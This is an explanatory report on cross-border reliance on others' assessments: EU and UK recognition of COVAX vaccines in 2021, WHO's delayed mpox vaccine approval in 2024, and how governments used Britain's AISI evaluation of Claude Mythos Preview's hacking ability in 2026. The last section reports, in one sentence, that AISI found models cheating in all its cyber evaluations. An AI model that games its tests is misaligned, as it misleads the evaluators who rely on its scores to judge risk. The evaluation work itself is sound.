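As travel resumed in mid-2021, governments had to decide whether to accept vaccines that other countries had chosen. The EU and Britain were both major funders of COVAX, which supplied only WHO-listed vaccines, but at first neither fully accepted people's vaccination with them at its borders.

Countries that relied on a WHO listing could still face these travel rules, because the listing could not oblige other governments to accept the same vaccines.

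### What the EU certificate required

The EU launched its Digital COVID Certificate on 1 July 2021 to ease travel between its 27 member states, some of which already exempted vaccinated people from quarantine and testing. The certificate was a free digital or paper record of a vaccination, a negative test or a recovery from COVID-19.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/953* (2021) required any member state that waived restrictions for vaccinated travellers to accept other member states' certificates for vaccines with EU-wide authorization. At the time these were the Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines. Each state could choose whether to accept vaccines that WHO had listed or that a single member state had authorized, as Hungary had done with Sputnik V. The preamble encouraged states to accept the WHO-listed ones. According to the preamble, the rules differed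 because EU authorization let every member state rely on the trial data and the consistency of the batches.

Covishield was in the optional group, because the EU authorization covered only AstraZeneca's own product, Vaxzevria.

A member state could give people vaccinated outside the EU an EU certificate on request, but it did not have to do so for a vaccine that was not authorized on its territory. Under a separate EU recommendation of 20 May on entry from other continents, states should admit people who had received an EU-authorized vaccine and could admit those who had received a WHO-listed one. Travellers did not legally need the certificate, but without it they had to check the rules of each country they planned to visit.

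### Objections from Africa and India

Covishield was the only vaccine available in most African countries, according to *Travellers Vaccinated with Covishield ‘Should’ be Allowed into European Union* (Cullinan, 2021). In their *Statement on Covishield and the European Union (EU) Digital COVID Certificate*, the African Union and Africa CDC welcomed the certificate but warned that its rules "put at risk the equitable treatment" of people vaccinated through COVAX, which the EU helped to fund. They wanted the EU to make acceptance of COVAX vaccines mandatory (*AU, Africa CDC concerned about EU blockade of travelers over vaccines*, Radio Tamazuj, 2021).

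Matshidiso Moeti, WHO's director for Africa, said the EU should accept all eight vaccines that WHO had listed, including the two Chinese ones, rather than just four, according to Health Policy Watch's *Most COVAX Vaccine Recipients Excluded*. COVAX made a similar appeal to all governments on 1 July. WHO's *Joint COVAX Statement on the Equal Recognition of Vaccines* (2021) warned of a "two-tier system" if governments accepted only some of the listed vaccines.

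COVAX also said that such rules were already damaging confidence in vaccines and reducing uptake, but it gave no figures. *Navigating travel in Europe during the pandemic* quotes WHO's director-general as saying that some countries, which he did not name, had refused certain vaccines for fear that their citizens would be denied entry elsewhere. Both effects are plausible, but these were claims rather than measurements, made by organizations campaigning to change the rules.

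India had more leverage than the African governments because it could restrict European travellers in return. NDTV reported that India would make people from the EU quarantine on arrival unless the EU accepted certificates for both Covishield and Covaxin. According to The Hindu, Indian officials pointed out that Covishield had gone to 95 countries, mostly low- and middle-income. The immediate harm to Indians was small, because EU countries were then admitting travellers from India only for essential reasons.

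India's demand was harder to justify for Covaxin than for Covishield, because WHO had already listed Covishield but would not list Covaxin until November. For Covaxin, India was in effect asking European governments to rely on India's regulator. Indian officials also argued that other countries should recognize every vaccine India had approved.

### Acceptance one country at a time

Member states began to use their discretion almost immediately. The Wire's *India Approaches EU States to Set Up Reciprocal Vaccine Certificate Recognition* (2021) reported on 1 July that Austria, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Slovenia and Spain had agreed to accept Covishield, as had Iceland, a non-EU country in the scheme. None of them accepted Covaxin. Estonia said it would accept every vaccine India had authorized, according to *Some European nations approve India’s Covishield vaccine*.

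Money9's *Covid travel* (2021) counted 16 countries that accepted Covishield by 22 July. Five days later, Africa CDC and the European Union's *Joint Statement by Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention* (2021) put the number at 19 of the 27 EU member states. The Wire says the first countries accepted it in response to India's request, so India's threat of quarantine probably helped. People vaccinated with Covishield in Africa also benefited, although their governments had not threatened quarantine.

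The remaining differences between countries' rules made travel unpredictable, because a person given Covishield could count as vaccinated in one country but not in another. Germany said it would treat Covishield like any other AstraZeneca vaccine, while Italy and Denmark insisted on vaccines that the EMA had approved (Stickings, 2021, *Covishield*).

The rules also affected some Britons, because Britain had given some people Indian-made doses. The National's *Why Covishield is not accepted in EU countries* (2021) describes a British couple whose airline would not let them fly to Malta because they had received Covishield.

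### Was it a double standard?

The EMA explained that vaccines are biological products, so even tiny differences in manufacturing can change the final product. Medical Xpress' *Indian AstraZeneca vaccine not approved for EU* (2021) reported that EU law therefore requires the agency to assess each manufacturing site and its production process. The EMA had not assessed the Serum Institute's process for Covishield because nobody had applied. The EU's delegation to the African Union blamed the producers, saying they were "well informed of the procedure".

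Richard Mihigo of WHO's Africa office replied that Covishield was "exactly the same vaccine" as Vaxzevria. The two did share a design, but batches of a well-designed vaccine can still be faulty, as the contamination in Baltimore had shown that spring.

The EMA had approved AstraZeneca sites in the United States, South Korea and China, according to CNN material in Newsfront's *As African Union Reacts*, so Cullinan's explanation that Covishield lacked EU approval because it was not made in Europe cannot be right. The EMA could also add factories to an existing authorization. It approved another Vaxzevria site that December, according to The Pharma Letter's *EMA to up capacity for COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* (2021).

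This was a good reason to stop the Serum Institute from selling Covishield in Europe without an inspection, but a much weaker reason to quarantine people who had already received the vaccine. The EMA mentioned possible differences between the products but did not say that Covishield protected people less well. It also said it was not responsible for travel decisions, which were up to the European Commission and the member states.

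The Commission did not apply the EMA's reasoning consistently. Its spokesperson, Stefan De Keersmaecker, told Cullinan that travellers from outside the EU did not need a vaccine from an EU-approved factory to benefit from the May recommendation. But he described Covishield as a WHO-listed vaccine that member states could choose whether to accept. It is hard to see why the factory should matter when a traveller crossed from Germany into Italy if it did not matter when the same person entered the EU.

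The certificate was also poorly suited to checking factories, because it had to show the product's name and the company responsible for it, but not the factory or the batch number. According to Stickings, Britain recorded its Indian-made doses as Vaxzevria in its health service's app. Globetrender's *'Vaccine snobbery' will delay reopening of international travel* cites a newspaper report that Britain had given up to five million of these doses. A Serum Institute dose could therefore appear under an accepted name if it was given in London but an unaccepted one if it was given in Lagos.

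The people who had to quarantine could not solve the problem themselves, because only the companies could apply to the EMA for clearance. The Serum Institute had little commercial reason to hurry, since its main customers were India and COVAX. The Hindu reported that the Serum Institute and AstraZeneca were seeking clearance, but the Serum Institute still had not applied by the end of July.

The charge of a double standard is therefore partly right. The EU let any manufacturer submit a factory for approval, but it did not treat all vaccinated people equally. By late July, the EU and its member states had given COVAX about €3.2 billion, which helped supply Covishield to Africans on the basis of WHO's review. The EU then let member states disregard that review when the same Africans travelled. It replied that it had not chosen Covishield for COVAX. That is a fair point about procurement, but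 it does not explain why the vaccine should count for less at a border.

Member states had stronger reasons to hesitate over the two Chinese vaccines, because there was little evidence on older people and the EMA had not authorized any version of either vaccine.

### Britain's autumn rules: the place of vaccination

Britain's own regulator had approved Indian-made doses, so Britain could not use the EMA's argument. Its rules for England instead depended on where a person had been vaccinated. On 17 September, the UK government's *New system for international travel* (2021) announced that from 4 October, vaccinated travellers from an approved list of places would no longer need a test before departure, and would avoid quarantine and the test on the eighth day after arrival.

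The list already covered Europe and the United States. *International Travel Update* (Shapps, 2021), a letter from the transport secretary to Parliament, names the 17 countries and territories that joined it. They include Japan, Bahrain and Barbados, but none are in Africa or South Asia. People vaccinated anywhere else had to follow the rules for unvaccinated travellers, even if they had received the same vaccine. They had to take one test before departure and two after arrival, and isolate for 10 days unless they paid for an early release test.

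Britain's first guidance also did not list Covishield by name. The government added it on 22 September, The Quint reported, but kept India off the list of approved places, so the change did not help people vaccinated in India. India's foreign secretary had already called the policy discriminatory because Britain's own health service had used Covishield, according to Travel Tomorrow.

The rule also affected people vaccinated with doses Britain had donated. *New UK COVID Travel Policies that Discriminate Against African Vaccine Recipients Condemned* (Adepoju, 2021) reports that Britain had promised 100 million doses to poorer countries, most of them in Africa, with 80 percent going through COVAX. A Kenyan who received one of these doses would still count as unvaccinated at Heathrow. John Nkengasong, the director of Africa CDC, said this sent "a very challenging message" (The African Mirror,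 *Britain's non-recognition of Africa-administered vaccines regrettable*).

Africa CDC complained in a statement, reproduced in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Africa CDC [to 2 Oct 2021]* (2021), that Britain had given no reason for the rules. British officials then said it took time to set up a system for recognizing foreign certificates. Mihigo had also come to think the problem was the documents, not the vaccine.

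This was a more relevant reason than the EMA's. A WHO listing shows that experts have assessed a vaccine, but not that a particular traveller received it. Forgery was also a concern, and according to the EU's regulation, Europol had warned in February about the sale of fake test certificates.

But on 7 October, only three days after the rules took effect, the UK government's *Travel Update* (2021) announced that Britain would accept vaccinations from 37 more countries and territories, including India, Ghana and South Africa, from 11 October. Either Britain had almost finished checking their certificates when it excluded them, or the checks were less demanding than officials had implied.

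India had meanwhile carried out its threat, this time against Britain. It imposed a 10-day quarantine on British nationals, including vaccinated ones, according to Al Jazeera's *India imposes retaliatory COVID restrictions on British nationals* (2021). The quarantine may have sped up Britain's decision on India, but it does not explain why Britain accepted dozens of other places on the same day.

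### The United States and Britain adopt WHO's list

WHO could have offered governments a common standard for travel, but it opposed using vaccination certificates at borders while so many people had no access to a vaccine. Its guidance of 2 July said countries should not require proof of COVID-19 vaccination for entry or exit. The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the international spread of disease, supported that position. As *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* explains, they let countries require proof of yellow fever vaccination, but other health documents only where WHO recommended them. WHO had a good argument about fairness, but many countries introduced certificates anyway, each on its own terms.

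The United States used WHO's list to help decide which vaccines to accept from visitors. On 8 October, its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that visitors could enter with any of six vaccines that the FDA had authorized or WHO had listed, according to Global News (2021). The rule took effect on 8 November. It also accepted mixed doses of different vaccines, according to the White House's *Biden Administration Releases Additional Detail for Implementing a Safer, More Stringent International* (2021).

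The United States was now admitting travelers who had received Sinopharm's or Sinovac's vaccine, although the FDA had authorized neither for use at home. The two policies were consistent because the FDA had to decide what to give Americans, who had other vaccines available, while the border rule determined whether to exclude foreigners who had taken whatever their governments could get.

The CDC order defined an accepted vaccine partly as one "listed for emergency use" by WHO, so officials did not have to assess each new product. Covaxin met this definition when WHO listed it on 3 November, five days before the rule began. Sputnik V did not meet the definition, so a Sputnik V vaccination received in Argentina did not count for travel to the United States unless the CDC made a separate exception.

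The American rule was also harsher than Britain's on people without an accepted vaccine. Britain let them in but made them isolate, whereas most foreigners without one could not board a flight to the United States. Some people from countries with few vaccines were exempt, but tourists were not. The requirement lasted until 12 May 2023, according to NAFSA's *COVID-19 Vaccination Requirements for International Travelers to the United States Ended*.

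Britain followed on 22 November 2021. The UK government's *Travel update* (2021) added Sinovac, Sinopharm and Covaxin to England's accepted vaccines, noting that the United States already recognized WHO's list. Although Britain had accepted WHO's judgement of the vaccines, it still required travellers to have a certificate from one of the more than 135 countries and territories it had approved.

Wales sets its own health policy and made the same change on the same day. Its health minister, Morgan (2021), said the change was "not without risk" but that a separate Welsh rule would be difficult because most international travellers reached Wales through England.

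## Mpox in 2024: waiting for WHO after other regulators had approved

In 2021 most COVAX recipients cleared the AstraZeneca vaccine within about two weeks of WHO's listing. The mpox emergency of 2024 showed how much that speed depended on WHO starting its review promptly. Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is a viral disease related to smallpox that causes painful skin lesions and can kill. American and European regulators had already approved a vaccine against it, MVA-BN, made by the Danish company Bavarian Nordic. But when the disease spread through the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and its neighbours, Africans could get the vaccine only in clinical trials.

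### Five years from the FDA's approval to WHO's

Most of the dates below come from *The Exploding MPOX Global Health Emergency* (Finch, Halabi and Gostin, 2024), a legal briefing from Georgetown University. The date of the Congolese authorization comes from Michigan Public's *First doses of mpox vaccines arrive at the heart of Africa's outbreak* (2024), and the date WHO opened its emergency procedure comes from WHO (2024).

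| Date | Event | Time until WHO approved MVA-BN |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2019 | The FDA approves MVA-BN | Almost 5 years |
| July 2022 | The EMA approves it for mpox, and WHO declares a first mpox emergency | About 26 months |
| 27 June 2024 | The DRC authorizes MVA-BN and a Japanese vaccine, LC16m8 | 78 days |
| 7 August 2024 | WHO opens EUL for mpox vaccines | 37 days |
| 9 August 2024 | WHO invites manufacturers to apply | 35 days |
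| 14 August 2024 | WHO declares a second mpox emergency | 30 days |
| 5 September 2024 | The first donated doses reach the DRC | 8 days |
| 13 September 2024 | WHO approves MVA-BN | – |
| 19 November 2024 | WHO lists LC16m8 | 67 days after |

Once WHO asked for applications, it approved MVA-BN about as fast as it had listed Covishield in 2021. Nearly all the delay came before August 2024. LC16m8 took longer. Its maker, KM Biologics, applied on 23 August and waited 88 days, according to WHO's *Recommendation for an Emergency Use Listing of Freeze-dried Smallpox Vaccine*.

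WHO approved MVA-BN through prequalification rather than EUL. It based the decision on the company's data and the EMA's review, as EATG's *WHO prequalifies the first vaccine against mpox* (2024) reports. WHO gave LC16m8 an EUL, although EUL is meant for unlicensed products and Japan had licensed the vaccine for smallpox in 1975 and for mpox in 2022.

### Why the DRC's own authorization brought no doses

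The DRC had authorized both vaccines without waiting for WHO, but it still had to obtain them. Rigby (2024), in *Why mpox vaccines are only just arriving in Africa after two years*, reported for Reuters that MVA-BN cost $100 a dose, more than many low-income countries could afford. Gavi usually funds vaccines for such countries, and UNICEF buys them. Gavi had up to $500 million for mpox vaccines and their delivery, but as with COVAX in 2021, neither organization could normally buy a vaccine until WHO had approved it. Until then they could only help with donations, which depended on complicated talks between governments, according to ABS-CBN's *Why mpox vaccines, in use since 2022, are only just arriving*.

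The national authorization did matter for donations. Finch and colleagues write that the DRC could not take doses the United States had offered earlier because it had not yet approved the vaccine. The first 99,100 doses, donated by the European Union, arrived in Kinshasa ten weeks after the authorization and eight days before WHO's decision. So the DRC needed its own regulator's approval to accept donations, and WHO's approval before anyone could buy vaccines for it. Nearby Burundi, Uganda and Kenya had neither approval by early September, according to Health Policy Watch's *Will DRC Finally Get Mpox Vaccines This Week?*.

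Richer countries did not face this obstacle. In 2022, about 70 high- and middle-income countries started using mpox vaccines, many within weeks, because they could pay for doses and rely on their own regulators or on others'. WHO's rules left every government free to authorize a vaccine, but in practice WHO controlled what the poorest countries could get. WHO had made no decision on MVA-BN, and for Gavi and UNICEF this had the same effect as a refusal, except that a refusal might have come with published reasons.

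### Could WHO have started earlier?

Several officials and scientists told Rigby that WHO could have begun its approval process years earlier. Helen Rees, a member of Africa CDC's mpox emergency committee, called it "really outrageous" that Africa had been left behind again after COVID-19. An editorial in the Taipei Times (2024) blamed a "nest of interdependent approvals", in which Gavi waited for WHO and Bavarian Nordic waited to hear what Gavi would buy.

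WHO replied that it had not had enough data to start an approval in 2022 and had been working with the manufacturers since. "We will not take shortcuts," its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in late August. The evidence did have gaps. Researchers had mostly studied the vaccine in gay and bisexual men in rich countries, against the milder strain that spread worldwide in 2022. In the DRC most of the patients were children, and a new strain, clade Ib, had appeared there in September 2023. The virologist Marion Koopmans told the US public radio network NPR that nobody yet knew whether the vaccines would work against it.

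But WHO approved MVA-BN about a week after that report, so uncertainty about the new strain cannot have caused the delay. WHO may have lacked other information, such as manufacturing data. The Taipei Times mentions reports that Bavarian Nordic had already sent WHO the research behind its European approval. If so, WHO's explanation is harder to accept, though that research might not have covered everything WHO needed.

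WHO was also willing to accept limited evidence once it had decided to act. For LC16m8, its reviewers found only one human study linking the vaccine to protection against mpox, and that study measured immune responses in 26 people. They also considered monkey experiments and relied on Japan's regulator for the quality of the product. This was a reasonable basis for an emergency listing of a vaccine with a long safety record, and it suggests that imperfect data need not have stopped WHO in 2022.

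WHO did not have to declare an emergency in August 2024 before anyone could seek an emergency listing, although the Taipei Times gives that requirement as a legal reason for part of the delay. Under WHO's August 2022 procedure, the director-general can open EUL for a lesser emergency if he judges that this would serve public health. Tedros did so on 7 August, a week before the declaration. (WHO's report on LC16m8 says the declaration came first, but WHO announced the opening of EUL on 9 August, before there was any declaration.) WHO had also declared an international emergency over mpox from July 2022 to May 2023, and could have used EUL then. Prequalification, the route that MVA-BN eventually took, does not require an emergency.

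A more likely explanation is that mpox in Africa was a low priority. Ayoade Alakija, who co-chairs a global health partnership working for a fairer mpox response, said WHO's vaccine processes should have started a few years earlier. She did not blame WHO, which she said can only prioritise what its member states want. Attention to the disease faded after rich countries brought their own outbreaks under control.

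WHO designed EUL so that most of the review would happen before an emergency, but it missed that opportunity with mpox. Unlike with COVID-19, its experts had a finished vaccine and at least two years to review it.

### Buying before approval

On 23 August 2024 WHO relaxed the rule and let Gavi and UNICEF start buying mpox vaccines before it had approved them, according to The Express Tribune's *WHO allows partners to start mpox vaccine talks before approval* (2024). A week later UNICEF invited manufacturers to bid for conditional contracts, under which it could buy and ship doses as soon as funding was available, countries were ready and regulatory requirements were met.

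The change came three weeks before WHO approved MVA-BN, so it could have saved at most three weeks. But it shows that waiting for WHO's approval before starting to buy was a policy, which WHO and its partners could have changed in 2022. The risk would have been small, because a conditional contract lets the buyer negotiate price and volume early without sending anyone an unapproved vaccine.

Some critics wanted to go further. The Taipei Times called for quickly adopting American and European approvals, as the US programme for treating HIV abroad already does with medicines. Finch and colleagues complained that WHO and poorer countries had not made clear how an FDA or EMA review could legally supplement or replace a national one.

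Skipping WHO altogether would have left the DRC without advice it needed. The American and European approvals at the time covered only a two-dose course for adults. WHO recommended a single dose where supplies were short and supported "off-label" use in children, meaning use outside the terms of the licence. But WHO could have given this advice while UNICEF was already negotiating contracts.

### What an earlier approval would not have fixed

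Price would have remained a problem. According to Oxfam America's *Africa to receive just 10% of doses needed to control mpox outbreak*, MVA-BN cost $65 a dose through UNICEF, making it the second most expensive vaccine UNICEF distributed. Africa CDC thought the continent might need 10 million doses. Those would have cost $650 million before delivery, more than Gavi's entire mpox budget.

Donations were slow for reasons that had little to do with WHO. For two years, the United States had been ready to send doses to Africa. The Congolese government took months to talk to donors, and by late August it had still not officially asked Gavi for vaccines. It was also dealing with a war and several other epidemics. Even after the DRC had authorized MVA-BN, American doses were delayed while officials settled how to store them at the required −20°C.

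The first 10,000 American doses went to Nigeria instead, after several years of talks between the two governments. Nigeria had recorded 786 suspected cases that year and no deaths, while the DRC had recorded more than 27,000 suspected cases and 1,100 deaths since January 2023. By 17 September about 250,000 doses had reached Africa, or 2.5 percent of what Africa CDC said it needed.

Supply is harder to separate from the regulatory delay. In August Bavarian Nordic said it needed orders immediately to make large quantities that year. It later said it could supply 2 million doses in 2024 and another 11 million in 2025, according to Medical Brief. Gavi could not order without WHO's approval, and the company did not want to produce large quantities without orders. An approval in 2022 or 2023 would therefore probably have helped most by letting Gavi order earlier, if Gavi had been willing to pay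 before the outbreak became an international emergency.

The Taipei Times wrote that hundreds of people died while WHO's process stalled the vaccine. Hundreds did die in that period, but it is impossible to say how many of them an earlier approval would have saved. About four in five of the dead in the DRC were children, and MVA-BN was licensed only for adults. Vaccinating adults might still have protected some children by reducing spread at home.

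LC16m8 was the better candidate for children because it can be given from the age of one. Health workers have to prick it into the skin several times with a two-pronged needle, which takes training. Japan had promised the DRC 3.05 million doses before WHO listed the vaccine, as CIDRAP's *WHO grants emergency listing for Japan's LC16 mpox vaccine* reports. The DRC had authorized LC16m8 in June, so WHO's 88-day review did not legally block the donation, though a listing may have reassured its organizers.

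### Emergency Use Listing in 2026

WHO ended the mpox emergency on 5 September 2025, according to Gavi. WHO has also stopped taking new EUL applications for COVID-19 vaccines because COVID-19 is no longer an international emergency, as its *Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* explains. Developers of new COVID-19 vaccines now have to get a full licence and then apply for prequalification.

WHO still uses EUL for new emergencies. New Vision's *WHO adds diagnostic test for Ebola Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that on 17 May 2026 WHO declared an emergency over an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus in the DRC, with cases in Uganda. On 29 May WHO invited companies to submit tests for the virus. By 19 June, more than 20 manufacturers had expressed interest and WHO had asked for full files on five products (WHO, *Update on EUL for Bundibugyo Virus IVDs*, 2026). WHO listed the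 first test on 2 July, 34 days after the invitation and 46 days after declaring the emergency (WHO, 2026). This was fast, although a diagnostic test is simpler to assess than a vaccine.

WHO had no proven Bundibugyo vaccine to list. In August 2026 it advised using Ervebo, a licensed vaccine against a related Ebola virus, only in research, because nobody knew whether it worked against Bundibugyo. Vaccines designed for this virus were only about to enter a trial in the DRC in November, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). A faster listing procedure cannot help until such trials produce results.

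In 2024, Gavi and UNICEF were delayed and needed a special exception to start buying vaccine. They have since begun planning for that kind of delay. UNICEF says they want doses ready for rapid use once a vaccine proves effective and experts have recommended how to use it, including emergency use "prior to WHO EUL".

The August 2022 version of WHO's emergency use listing (EUL) procedure was still current in June 2026. That month, WHO published a draft revision of its prequalification procedure for vaccines, last revised in 2012 (WHO, 2026). This could matter more than a revised EUL procedure if the next emergency again involves a vaccine that other regulators have already licensed.

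The US withdrawal from WHO could make some future listings harder. WHO can rely on another regulator's review of a vaccine only if the two have agreed to share information, so it would need the FDA's cooperation for a vaccine that no other strong regulator had assessed. For MVA-BN, WHO could rely on the EMA's review instead.

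## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: one institute's test and the governments that read it

No international body assesses AI models for governments the way WHO assesses vaccines. In April 2026, the closest equivalent was a short public report by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that very few organizations could use.

The American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to the law firm CMS's note *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company decided not to release the model publicly and set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up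 call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* counted among them 12 large American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organizations that Anthropic did not name.

AISI had an agreement with Anthropic to evaluate its models. It published its results on 13 April, six days after the announcement.

### What AISI measured

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

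The harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

One complete success was enough to show that the model could do it, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its reliability precisely. By a rough calculation, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

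The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. The model started with access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second simulation, which focused on the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was not good evidence of whether it could attack the industrial ones.

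The AI Security Institute's results soon went out of date. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. Epoch AI, an independent research group, identifies this stronger version in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) as the one Project Glasswing's members had received on 7 April. If that is right, the institute's first report described a weaker model than the one already in use under the same name. Slovakia's regulator had similarly suspected that the Sputnik V doses it received were not the vaccine used in the published trial.

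In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) also said in *Updates on AISI's work* that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It is unclear how much this affected the April scores.

### Epoch AI's second look

Epoch AI published its review of the public evidence on the model on 11 June. It treated finding a software flaw and working out how to exploit it as separate skills, because an attacker needs both.

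The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The index included AISI's tests, so it was only a partly independent check on AISI's results.

The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 major organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, so people were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much running them.

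The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Curl is only one project, and one of the most heavily checked in the world, so the model may do better on ordinary software. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

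### How British officials used the test

Ministers used the result within two days. On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AISI had found Mythos far more capable at hacking than any model it had assessed before. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for a free warning service.

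Kendall and Jarvis left out AISI's warning about well-defended systems. They also wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every four months. AISI had estimated in February that the length of the tasks models could complete in a narrow set of tests was doubling every 4.7 months. These omissions probably did little harm, because companies needed the recommended precautions anyway and AISI's finding applied to the many firms with weak defences.

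Other officials also cited the test. Jarvis mentioned it in a speech to the cyber security industry, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (UK government, 2026). Black, at the communications regulator Ofcom, linked to AISI's evaluation in *Letter to operators of an essential service on cyber security implications* and told operators that Ofcom expected them to follow advice from the National Cyber Security Centre.

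The Bank of England took longer to make use of AISI's work. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, first said that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). On 22 April an industry group that the Bank had convened called the financial sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, told firms to get ready to fix flaws faster and in larger numbers. Their statement does not mention Mythos or AISI, and says it introduces no new expectations.

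The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, relies on AISI much more openly. It bases its account of what the new models can do in a cyberattack mainly on AISI's tests, and repeats that those tests had no active defenders. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee then considered questions that AISI had not, such as how soon criminals might get similar models and whether banks could repair their systems in time. In the worst of the Committee's three scenarios, unrepaired flaws pile up and the risk of an attack on the whole financial system rises.

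This is close to reliance as WHO defines it. The committee gave weight to another body's assessment, added what it knew about British banks and reached its own conclusion. In July, Bailey (2026) told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* that the Bank's cyber stress tests would probably have to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once. The Bank was also considering whether to expect firms to have stronger recovery systems. But relying on AISI was easier than relying on a foreign body, because the Bank and AISI are both British public bodies and can talk directly.

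The Bank was less careful about the point Epoch AI had raised two weeks before the committee met. It wrote that AISI's tests suggested some of the strongest recent gains were in finding weaknesses. It also cited Mozilla, which had fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Even an increase that large could come from a bigger search rather than a better model.

### Readers abroad

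The fullest use of the results outside Britain came from economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) used AISI's results on Mythos Preview and a rival model from OpenAI, and added their own estimate that a full attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing. They urged authorities to get such models to defenders before attackers had them. These were their own views, not a decision by the bank or its members.

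They also give Mythos Preview's success rate on expert-level tasks as 68.6 percent, compared with 73 percent in AISI's April report. Their figure for the increase in Firefox fixes, sixfold, differs from other figures too, and they explain neither difference.

No clear public case has emerged of a government outside Britain citing AISI's evaluation as grounds for a decision. Asian financial supervisors acted quickly, but they seem to have reacted mainly to the companies' announcements. Singapore's central bank issued an advisory to financial firms on 17 April, four days after AISI published. Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI Driven Threats* (2026), a consultancy's summary, attributes the advisory to the launches of Mythos and an OpenAI cyber security model. Tech Wire Asia reported that Singapore's government had no access to Mythos and that a minister said it was working with partners that did.

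Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA (2026), referred in a circular of 29 May to findings by "several A.I. firms and research institutes". AISI may well be one of them, but the regulator does not name any in that passage. It had already told Reuters that it would introduce a new framework for testing how banks respond to and recover from attacks, according to iTnews' *ASIC, APRA among regulators monitoring Anthropic's Mythos*.

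American officials had less need for a British report. The US Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called in the heads of Wall Street banks in April, according to Insurance Journal's *Asia Regulators Raise Scrutiny on Banks Amid Mythos AI Fears* (2026).

Some of these officials had probably read AISI's evaluation. They may not have needed to cite it, because they were telling banks to improve their defences, which was good advice even if Anthropic had exaggerated. Approving a vaccine based on someone else's review is a much bigger commitment, and in 2021 governments usually said whose review they were using.

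According to CMS's *AI and cyber risk* (2026), Anthropic also agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on weaknesses that Mythos had found. The briefing could give them details that AISI had not published, but the information would come from the developer.

Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported Kendall's statement on 28 April that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI. She named France, Germany and Canada as partners. AISI belongs to her department, so she had reason to promote it, but some agreements did follow. AISI announced one with Australia's AI safety institute on 25 May, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on 30 June. In July an international network of such institutes met in Seoul to work on best practice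 in evaluation.

AISI's public summaries of these arrangements mention shared methods and research, but not confidential results on particular models, which would be the equivalent of the vaccine files that WHO shared with regulators. The partners seem to have wanted to learn how to test models themselves, which is a sensible long-term aim but would not have helped them judge Mythos Preview that spring.

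Countries without their own testers also had to be careful with second-hand accounts. An article from CEPA, an American think tank, claims AISI had warned that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure". AISI had not reported this. The network Mythos took over was undefended, and in April the model had not finished the industrial simulation.

### The European Commission asks for access

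The European Commission could read AISI's public report, but it wanted access to the model. In April, Politico spoke to officials from eight national cyber security agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency said it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it was willing to deal with Europe to some extent. The Decoder blamed Europe's lack of expertise. The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to hire specialists, while AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had already tested at least 16 models. The EU's legal position was also weak, because Anthropic had not put the model on the European market and the Commission could not fine developers like Anthropic until August.

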